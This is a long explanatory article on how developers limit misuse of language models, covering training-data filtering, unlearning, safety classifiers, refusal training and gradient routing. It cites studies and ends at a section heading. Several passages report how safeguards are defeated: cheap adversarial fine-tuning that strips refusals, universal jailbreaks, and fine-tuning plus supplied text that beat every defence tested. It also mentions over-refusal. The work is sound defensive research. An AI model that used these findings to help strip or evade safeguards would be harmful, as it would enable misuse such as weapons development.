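# Limiting what AI models know or may do to prevent misuse, and whether training them to refuse reduces risk

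## Three restraints: on knowledge, on permitted use and on willingness

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions on almost any subject that people have written about. Some of what they contain is dual-use knowledge, which can be used for both good and harm. The virology behind a vaccine, for example, is also relevant to making a dangerous virus. Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm, and the main concerns are biological weapons and attacks on computer systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons.

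A developer can restrain a model in three broad ways. It can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, block certain requests and answers in the service around the model, or train the model to decline. Each acts at a different point in the making of a model, which explains most of its strengths and weaknesses.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The developer gathers a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet, and the model learns to predict how each passage continues. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A model that has learned some virology predicts virology papers better than one that has not, so the model acquires such knowledge as a by-product of learning to predict text. The knowledge is stored in the model's weights, the numerical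 parameters that turn an input into an output.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. Developers use it to turn a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions, and also for refusal training, which teaches the model to decline requests for certain content. The model as it stood before refusal training is the base model. (Many engineers keep that term for the raw product of pretraining, but for misuse the useful comparison is before and after the refusals went in.)

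Evaluators often want a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse, because it shows what the model can do without restraints. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) first estimates the risk such a version would pose, then estimates how much the safeguards reduce that risk.

### One request under each restraint

Suppose that someone asks for help in producing a dangerous virus.

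If the developer removed the relevant papers before pretraining (data filtering), or altered the trained model so that it no longer shows what it learned from them (unlearning), the model may well still answer, but the answer will be vague or wrong. It will be little help to the person, or to a vaccine researcher who asks the same thing for a good reason.

A restraint on permitted use leaves the model's knowledge intact. A safety classifier, which is a separate and usually smaller model, checks each request and can block it before it reaches the main model. Another may check the answer on its way to the user. Because these classifiers are separate from the main model, the operator can apply different rules to different people. The operator can also check identities, suspend accounts, and allow a verified virologist to make requests that would be blocked for others. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li,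 Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar split for unlearning, in which everyday users would get the unlearned model and approved researchers and security professionals would get the unrestricted one.

A model trained to refuse receives a harmful request and has the knowledge to answer it, but declines. Because the knowledge is still in the weights, rewording the request or training the model further may bring it out. The model can also refuse legitimate requests, which is known as over-refusal.

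A blocked request and a refused one can look much the same to a user, but SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why the difference matters. Before OpenAI released the model in November 2026, SecureBio tested it with full safeguards, with the biological classifiers switched off, and in an unreleased variant with no biological safeguards. On a set of requests about evading screening, every version with full safeguards refused. An early version without the classifiers rarely did, so almost all the protection at that point came from the service rather than the model. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set even with the classifiers off.

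### Expected harm and the next-best source

A rough account of the risk needs four quantities:

*added harm ≈ number of attempts × chance of getting usable help × added chance of success from that help × damage per success*

Refusals and classifiers lower the chance that a person gets usable help from a model. If the model lacks the relevant knowledge, the help it does give adds less to that person's chance of success. Bans and reports to the police might reduce the number of attempts, though this is hard to measure. None of the three restraints reduces the damage from a successful attempt, which depends on things like vaccine stockpiles and outbreak detection.

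Clymer and colleagues give a more careful version, in which time does the work. Let *a* be the expected number of attempts, *D* the damage from a success, *f(t)* the distribution of the time that people are prepared to spend, and *p(t)* the chance of success after time *t*. The assistant's uplift, the difference it makes compared with a world in which nobody deployed it, is then

$$U = aD\int_0^\infty \left[p_{\text{with}}(t) - p_{\text{without}}(t)\right] f(t)\,dt$$

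The model treats safeguards as a delay. Someone who would need ten days with an unguarded assistant needs ten days plus the time it takes to get round the safeguards, and some people give up. On this view, a safeguard can be worth having even if it can be broken, but one that delays an attacker by only an hour does very little. The model assumes a fixed number of attempts, so it leaves out deterrence, and Clymer and colleagues themselves call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

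The rough formula counts only the harm a model adds to what attackers could do without it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a hundred people a year attempt an attack, and each success does 1,000 units of damage. Each person has a 1% chance of success with the internet alone and a 3% chance with full help from a hosted model, one that runs on its developer's own computers. Without restraints, the model gives usable help to half of them, so it adds 100 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 1,000 units of expected harm a year. Refusals and blocks that cut the chance of usable help from 50% to 5% reduce the added harm to 100 units. If data filtering is used instead, and the model can then raise the chance of success only to 1.4%, the added harm is 200 units.

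Now suppose that anyone can also download a model that gives a 2.5% chance of success, and that everyone who gets nothing better uses it.

| Total expected harm per year (invented numbers) | Internet is the only alternative | A downloadable model is also available |
|---|---|---|
| No hosted model | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Hosted model, no restraints | 2,000 | 2,750 |
| Hosted model with refusals and blocks | 1,100 | 2,525 |
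| Hosted model with knowledge filtered out | 1,200 | 2,500 |

The same refusals and blocks that saved 900 units now save 225, because the people they stop can use another model. In practice, not everyone would switch, since some people will not know about the other model or will lack the skill to run it. Still, the benefit of a restraint on one model can be no larger than the gap between that model and the next-best source.

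Researchers call the difference from such a baseline marginal risk, and the choice of baseline is contentious. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for stating the increase in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. It also warns that if each company counts its rivals' expected models in the baseline, each can use the recklessness it expects of the others to justify its own. In the invented example, the hosted model's contribution falls from 1,000 to 250 when the downloadable model appears, while total harm rises. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which developers measure against shifting baselines and nobody notices the rise in absolute risk.

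Companies do release models on this reasoning. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published with the company's first downloadable model in November, rates Beam as "Limited" for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for loss of control. The rating means that Beam does not materially add to the threats from comparable models that people can already download. Because the rating is relative, it could be accurate even if all of those models were dangerous. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is cheaply available elsewhere, but finds that most evaluations do not systematically measure against such baselines. It also says that a comparison on release day cannot establish how later fine-tuning will change the model.

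### Hosted and open-weight models

People use a hosted model over the internet, so its developer can watch for misuse, fix a safeguard for everyone at once, and withdraw access. Anyone can download and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. The developer cannot undo their publication, because copies remain on other machines even if the original site removes the files.

Publishing a model's weights affects the three restraints differently. Classifiers, identity checks and bans run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to copies run elsewhere. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but anyone who has them can undo it by adversarial fine-tuning, which means fine-tuning a model to restore or add a harmful capability. This was cheap even when GPT-4 was current. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* mentions a study that put the cost at under $200 for several of Meta's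 Llama models. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge still lacks it after release, and someone has to find that knowledge and add it before the model can provide it.

A simulation by Clymer and colleagues shows how much a developer gains by hosting its model and keeping control of it. They assumed that a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards for any question, suddenly became available. With their example settings, misuse risk took three months to pass the acceptable threshold, because an attack takes a novice a long time to carry out. A developer that can repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month therefore stays below the threshold. The developer of a model whose weights have been published can do neither. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of its open-weight model gpt-oss, gives more weight than the company's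 earlier releases did to harm beyond what existing models already allow, because no meaningful intervention is possible after release.

None of this makes hosted models safe by default, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) warns against assuming that it does, given how often their safeguards have failed. People can also switch from a restrained hosted model to an open-weight one. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, a model comparable to a leading hosted one will be available to download within about a year, without the same restraints unless its developers add them.

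Curating training data is the only one of the three restraints that acts before the model has learned anything. Bengio and colleagues call filtering effective against some undesired capabilities and promising as a way to make open-weight models resist tampering. They report that removing harmful examples from the training data can prevent adversarial fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences that developers add afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities. They also note that filtering at this scale is expensive, that filters make errors, and that removing text can lower the quality of what remains. Harmful passages are hard to identify because the text is in many languages and whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context. Filtering also seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge, such as virology, than on narrow behaviours.

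### Measuring dangerous knowledge

To check whether a restraint on knowledge has worked, researchers need a test that does not itself teach people to build weapons. They usually use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that Li and colleagues published in 2024. Their paper reports 4,157 questions, and *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes a public dataset of 3,668. The questions cover precursors to hazardous knowledge, components of it and closely related topics, and specialists removed anything they judged sensitive.

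Each question has four options, so picking at random scores 25% on average. If a model recalls some answers and picks at random on the rest, a score of *s* means that it recalls a share (*s* − 0.25) / 0.75 of the answers. Li and colleagues' unlearning method lowered the biology score of a small model, Zephyr-7B, from 65.5% to 29.3%. By that formula, the share of answers it recalled fell from 54% to about 6%. The method also removed introductory virology knowledge, which is harmless but closely related to the harmful material.

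Scores on WMDP's public questions do seem to track more dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and their models scored about as well on these as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. They caution that although a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows.

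A model's knowledge does not automatically give its user practical skill, either. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on harmless tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Models of that period were already beating experts on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting, yet they often gave these novices incorrect sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

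The trial does not rule out that the models helped. So few people finished in either group that the result is compatible with a success rate for model users anywhere from a quarter to about two and a half times the internet-only rate. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task, and the models are now more than a year old. Results may differ for work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, compares this trial with a study of biosecurity-relevant tasks that involved no laboratory work, in which novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with the internet alone.

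## Filtering dangerous text out of the training data

Most leading developers filter some harmful text out of their training data, but they say little about what they remove or what difference it makes. OpenAI said it reused GPT-4o's filters to remove text about hazardous biology from the training data of its open-weight model gpt-oss. "They are incredibly secretive," Stella Biderman of the non-profit research group EleutherAI said of such companies in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

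To measure a filter's effect, researchers must train at least two models from scratch, with the filter as the only difference between them. EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, did this for *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They released the models and described the filter in enough detail for others to rebuild it.

### A blocklist and a classifier

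O'Brien and colleagues filter training documents in two stages, the first of which uses a blocklist of scientific terms. To build the list, they had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, go through about 15,000 of the 24,453 biology papers collected for WMDP, which contain the kind of knowledge that test measures. The model picked out terms that seldom appear in ordinary writing, then checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. The researchers discarded terms that were just as common in general biology, which left 6,178. A text search then flagged every training document that contained two or more of them.

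A document can mention pathogens without containing dangerous knowledge, as a notice asking people to cover their coughs might. The second stage is therefore a classifier, a small language model that reads each flagged document and estimates the probability that it contains the target knowledge. It was trained on 198,184 labelled documents. Because scientific papers are very different from most web text, these included papers that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, and about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged and Llama had labelled.

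The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The "weak" filter did the same in the main part, but in the final stage it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared, so it removed only 4.96%. Cleared documents replaced the removed ones, so the model still trained on about as much science.

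The blocklist removes far more than it needs to. A random sample of its terms includes "bioinformatics" and "antimicrobial surfaces". Llama classified only about 11% of the 75,000 flagged web pages as containing the target knowledge, so the strong filter probably discards nearly eight harmless documents for each relevant one. The classifier could have been much more selective. One variant removed flagged documents only if the classifier gave them a probability of at least 50%, which eliminated less than 1% of the pretraining documents. O'Brien and colleagues set the weak filter's threshold at about 1% instead, because they preferred losing harmless text to missing harmful text. Even the most thorough use of both stages added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

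### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion had a larger share of scientific papers and question-answer pairs. The models all had the same architecture, settings and amount of training text, so any large difference between them was probably due to the filter.

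Many WMDP questions can be answered correctly without knowing the subject. Someone who always picks the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three language models that were given only the answers each got at least half right. A formula that converts scores into knowledge by assuming random guesses will therefore overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868. They also used a second version of the test, which never shows the model the options together. In this version, they compute the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice.

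| Filter in main stage / final stage | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, answers scored separately | MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist / blocklist ("strong") | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist / both stages ("weak") | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages / both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

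When each answer option was scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance when shown all the options together, perhaps because general knowledge of biology is enough to rule out some wrong answers. The strong filter lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general ability, by less than two points, and the weak filter lowered them hardly at all.

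These models were weak, however. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model answered about half of WMDP's biology questions correctly, and used the rest of their budget for filtering experiments. It is hard to tell from these results how much knowledge filtering would remove from a model that knows ten times as much.

### Resistance to fine-tuning

More impressively, further training did not fully restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on biology papers of the kind the filter had targeted, for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one update of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model at the end. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models had generally failed within several hundred steps.

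EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same work, calls this resistance rather than robustness. The group does not expect a filter to hold against people with unlimited good data, but hopes it will be enough against those who have little.

Reversing the filter costs little. The fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two processors. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single run costs about $50 and concludes that anyone with suitable data could reverse the filter for less than $100. That may be slightly too low, because the filtered models had not fully caught up when the runs ended, but even a cost of a few hundred dollars would make no practical difference.

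An attacker's main obstacle may be getting the data for fine-tuning. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a good fine-tuning set might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. They also say nobody has studied how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the harm it can do. So filtering might stop a novice with a downloaded model and no training in biology, but it would hardly slow a group with a competent virologist and someone who knows how to fine-tune.

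### Circuit breaking, and information in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which developers apply to a model after pretraining. When a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Circuit breaking adds small trainable components to several layers and trains them on examples of harmless and harmful text. The training keeps the activations for harmless text as they were, but pushes those for harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones. The later layers then lack the information they need to produce a coherent answer.

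Filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well before anyone tampered with the models. Circuit breaking did better when the model could see the answer options, and filtering did better when it could not. But circuit breaking scrambles knowledge while leaving it in the weights, and a little fine-tuning brought it back. Even fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text restored it, whereas the filtered models learned nothing about the forbidden subject from such text. A company that fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard without noticing.

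Circuit breaking can help where filtering fails. To test whether filtered models could use information in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write a question from each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. Without the abstracts, the filtered models did little better than chance. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model, because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to use facts supplied in the prompt. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking often failed to answer correctly even when the abstract contained the answer.

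The researchers then combined the two attacks, fine-tuning a model and also giving it the text. None of the defences they tested, alone or in combination, stopped this. The experiment was easier for the attacker than real life in one respect, because the model was always given the right passage. A person looking for help with a weapon would have to find the passage first, or have a model that could.

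O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the models false biology by training them on papers that Claude had rewritten with errors. This did no better than filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

Filtering also seems better at keeping facts out of a model than at preventing bad behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from the pretraining data, the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request, but it can learn a precise scientific fact only from the few documents that contain it.

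### Anthropic's filter for weapons information

In the same month, Anthropic published an experiment on filtering a wider range of information, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, put most of their effort into choosing the classifier, and compared six methods. The one that needed the least compute counted names from a list of dangerous items. Another, which also needed little compute, learned from pairs of adjacent words. A more elaborate method used a "canary" model specialised in harmful text, and flagged a document if the canary predicted it much better than an ordinary model did. The remaining methods used a language model to judge documents against a "constitution", a written statement of what counts as harmful. One version used a small model trained for this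 on labelled examples. Another gave the constitution as an instruction to the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they made some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce the harmless documents, and a version that does not refuse answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful ones. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged; 1 is perfect. The instructed Claude scored highest at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run over a whole pretraining collection, so they mainly used the small model.

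They then pretrained models in pairs, one on unfiltered text and one on filtered text. To keep the amounts equal, they started the filtered set from a larger pool. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction. That figure counts only the part of each score above 25%, the level of guessing. The share that survived the filter was

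$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

Filtering removed a third of the model's lead over chance, or about three correct answers per hundred questions. The fraction is large because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance. It is also quite uncertain. If the two margins of error are independent, the drop is 2.9 points, give or take 0.6, which is between about a quarter and two-fifths of the lead. By the same calculation, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed half of its model's lead when the answer options were visible, and more than four-fifths when they were not.

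The filter had no significant effect on the model's performance in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or ordinary chemistry and biology. A developer could therefore use it with little loss of ability, though the gain would be small.

The instructed Claude, which had scored highest in the first test, did badly in practice. Chen and colleagues combined it with the small fine-tuned model in a two-step filter, then trained a model on the text that the filter let through. Scores on the weapons questions went up slightly. The researchers suggest that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents, and that harm is too subtle to define in an instruction, so a model learns it better from examples. The test may also have favoured Claude, which had written the documents it was judging. A high score on synthetic documents did not predict how a filter would perform in pretraining,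 so a developer who reports only that score gives very little evidence that the filter works.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

Both experiments kept or discarded whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives an example of why this is wasteful. An article about growing vegetables in water mentions in passing that a sterile growing environment avoids *E. coli* and salmonella. A document filter must either discard the whole article or keep the sentence about disease. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from scraps of it in the English pages it was trained on.

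A token filter marks individual words and phrases. Rathi and Radford tried two ways of handling them. The first, which they call loss masking, lets the model see a marked token as context but never trains it to predict that token. The second, removal, also replaces the token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it. Removal makes the surrounding text less coherent but gives the model less to learn from.

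The researchers trained a classifier to label tokens, because people cannot mark every token in a pretraining collection by hand. They began with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can often describe, such as "references to health and medical information". They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature. They then trained a much smaller model, which takes much less compute to run, to reproduce these labels.

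Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, which had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to do anything dangerous but could learn some medicine. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. In models with 521 million parameters, they varied how much the two filters removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, the token filter consistently caused a smaller loss of biology knowledge.

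They measure a filter's strength by how much it slows training, meaning how many times more computation the filtered model used than an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 times with document filtering and more than 7,000 times with token removal. Both filters became more effective as the models grew.

The filtered models scored near chance on two tests drawn from medical exams. Their scores in other subjects stayed about the same, except for a small loss in biology after token filtering. The effect of token filtering was also obvious in the models' free-form answers to health questions, one of which began, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria."

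Removing a subject's tokens from the training data can make it easier to train a model to refuse questions about that subject, even though the model might be less able to recognise them. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical tokens refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing more of the other questions. The model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Token removal probably helped because a model can easily tell words it has trained on from words it has not. The same models struggled to tell one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not expect them to make fine distinctions within the forbidden subject.

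Fine-tuning still brought the knowledge back, though more slowly. In the 1.8-billion-parameter models, reversing token removal took 13 times as much medical text as reversing the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP. Reversing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues had found that filtering had a far larger advantage over circuit breaking.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes a way to make filtering harder to reverse by also using the text it removes. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the method takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. With medicine again as the forbidden subject, this multiplied the fine-tuning needed to catch up with an unfiltered model by 3 in the smallest model and by 20 in one with about a billion parameters, and the effect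 grew with model size. Token filtering had about twice the effect of document filtering in this comparison, a smaller advantage than Rathi and Radford's results would suggest.

The absolute amounts of text were small. The document-filtered model caught up after about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, and the best-protected one after 2.1 million. In *Deep Ignorance*, 300 million tokens had not been enough, but the two experiments measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi count a model as caught up when it predicts medical prose as well as an unfiltered one, and it can probably get most of the way there by picking up vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* used WMDP, which tests particular facts, and a model needs far more text to come across enough of them. Claims that one method is ten or twenty times more resistant than another therefore mean little unless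 they specify what counts as catching up, and neither experiment's criterion shows when a model becomes useful to an attacker.

### Narrow filters, broad filters and search

A serious objection to filtering a leading model's training data is that text expressly about weapons is only a small part of what the model would draw on to help make one, and the rest is ordinary biology and chemistry. If this is right, removing only the weapons text would leave a capable model able to work out much of what is missing, while removing the science as well would make it far less useful to researchers, who vastly outnumber attackers.

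Anthropic's experiment gives the objection some support. The filter that left the model's other abilities intact lowered its score on dangerous knowledge by three points. When Chen and colleagues filtered more aggressively, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology. In 2026 Anthropic called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. The company turned instead to confining dual-use knowledge to a removable part of the model.

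O'Brien's reply is based on the results of *Deep Ignorance*, where a crude filter removed nearly a tenth of the documents, most of them harmless, and general scores barely changed. EleutherAI concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much, and expects better filters to achieve more while removing far less. The filtering method also affects how much general knowledge is preserved. The weak filter, which replaced what it removed with other scientific text, preserved more than the strong filter, which made no such replacement.

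This answers only part of the objection. The general tests in *Deep Ignorance* stop at about the level of a college course, and WMDP itself includes questions on viral vectors, the modified viruses that gene therapy uses to carry genes into cells. A filtered model's poor performance on those questions counts as a success in the experiment, but for a gene therapist it is the loss that the objection predicts. Benchmark scores can't settle whether filtering is worth that loss.

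Protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of words, provide some evidence on narrow and broad filters. Their developers usually publish the weights, and some leave out viral data as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models with filters of different widths. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the collection, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8%. In a model with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as much data as the narrowest but harmed viral predictions only 1.6 times as much. Performance on other proteins was almost the same with every filter, and a narrow filter mainly affected predictions for the virus families it had removed.

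This result supports narrow filters, but protein models are only loosely comparable to language models. A protein model learns little about one virus family from another, whereas a textbook chapter on cell biology helps a reader with all of them. The protection was also cheap to undo, since fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the largest model's performance for less than $80. The researchers note that most of these sequences are public. Even fine-tuning on data the filter had allowed recovered some of the lost performance on one task.

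A developer that hosts its own model can partly avoid the choice by keeping two versions. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public the filtered model and trusted users the complete one, as Li and colleagues proposed for unlearning. The developer could make the complete model by training the filtered one further on the missing text, instead of pretraining twice. Rathi and Radford found that this would be reasonably efficient for a developer but still expensive for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues propose a simpler option that makes use of a weakness of filtering. Because a filtered model can still use what it reads, the operator could let it consult a database of dual-use material only when it is working for a verified scientist.

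Text filtered out of the training data can still be on the internet, where a model with a search tool may find it. In 2025 most people used models as chatbots, and O'Brien and colleagues argued in a footnote to their paper that a model with a search tool would probably add little, because a person could run the same searches. O'Brien (2026) withdrew this argument in autumn 2026, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*. Models now search, read and carry out long tasks by themselves, and O'Brien, who knows how to code, still gets "tremendous uplift" from them. O'Brien also wrote that the paper should have stressed that filtering prevents learning but is "insufficient in the open-weight threat model".

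The stronger objection to filtering is that a model with no dangerous knowledge in its weights could still find a paper, understand it and explain the next step. This would be true even if the filter were perfect. The operator of a hosted model can run classifiers on its searches and answers. But if those classifiers work well, they would also catch a model reciting what it remembers, which makes filtering a second line of defence. Filtering may still be useful in that role. Rathi and Radford point out that a model which has to reason through an unfamiliar subject writes much more about it, which gives a classifier more text to check.

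Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to a search engine with no classifiers to block dangerous material. The filter then protects only against people who cannot find the right documents or don't recognise them when they do, and that group will shrink as models get better at searching. Rathi and Radford also warn that a large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters and O'Brien's had 6.9 billion, so public experiments have not yet shown whether filtering keeps getting more effective as models grow or starts to fail at some size.

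## Confining dangerous knowledge to removable parts of a model

Filtering removes data before training starts, so a developer that wants a second version with different knowledge has to train a second model. A vaccine laboratory, for example, needs virology but not cybersecurity, while a security firm needs the reverse. Each sensitive subject that can be included or left out doubles the number of possible versions. If there are four such subjects and customers might need any combination of them, filtering requires 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 training runs.

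A developer could train one model on filtered text and then fine-tune a copy on each subject, but it would have to run every copy, including those that hardly anyone uses. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes little compute, avoids this. The developer freezes the filtered model and trains a small set of extra weights for each subject, which it can attach or detach as needed.

Researchers have also tried to get the same result from a single training run. The model trains on all the text, but the developer controls which weights learn from which parts, so that knowledge of each sensitive subject ends up in weights the developer can delete.

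### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, knowledge of a subject spreads through the whole model. After each batch of text, the training program calculates the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the text, and the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, made these adjustments depend on the text. In the simplest version of the idea, training on text *x* changes the weight θ<sub>j</sub> by

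$$\Delta\theta_j = -\eta\, m_j(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

where *L* is the loss, η sets the size of the step, and *m<sub>j</sub>(x)* is a multiplier that the developer chooses. If the multiplier is 1, the weight learns from the text as usual. If it is 0, the weight helps to predict the text but learns nothing from it.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues confined what a model learned about the word "California" to one of the many numbers that each layer passes to the next. After training, that number was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", words they had not confined. They call this effect absorption. Once some weights have become useful for a topic, they also help to predict related unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the other weights to learn from.

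Cloud and colleagues then tried to confine virology knowledge in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing just 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small group of neurons. Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model, raising its loss by 1.69 on the biology papers collected for WMDP and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They repaired the model with brief fine-tuning on web text, then tried to restore the virology knowledge by training on two examples from the biology papers. Loss ended up 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text, so the method had removed something specific to biology, though crudely.

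### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined this method in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to confine its knowledge of biology to a small part of each layer, including 64 of the layer's 4,096 neurons. Biology text could change only the weights in these parts. They switched those weights off for some of the other text, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them, and trained on the remaining text in the ordinary way. After training, they deleted the weights set aside for biology.

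They compared the result with two filters, one that removed biology articles and one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science articles. To make the losses easier to interpret, they calculated how much less computation an ordinary model would need to predict the same text equally well.

| Computation lost, compared with ordinary training | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, earth science | General knowledge |
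|---|---|---|---|
| Biology filtered out | 95% | 7% | 10% gain |
| Related sciences filtered out too | 96% | 67% | 15% gain |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge and did less damage to knowledge of related sciences than the broad filter did. The filters improved the models' general knowledge because the training time they saved went to other articles.

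Masking also worked well when some labels were missing. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish children's stories, but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the remaining weights. A filter that missed the same stories would have let the model learn from all of them. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

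The method can weaken even the complete model, which is a drawback for a developer that wants to give that model to vetted users. Because so few weights could learn from the biology text, the Wikipedia model had lost the benefit of 85% of the computation spent on biology even before deletion. Looser settings reduced that loss to 30%, but they also reduced the loss after deletion from 99% to 88%.

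### GRAM's update rule

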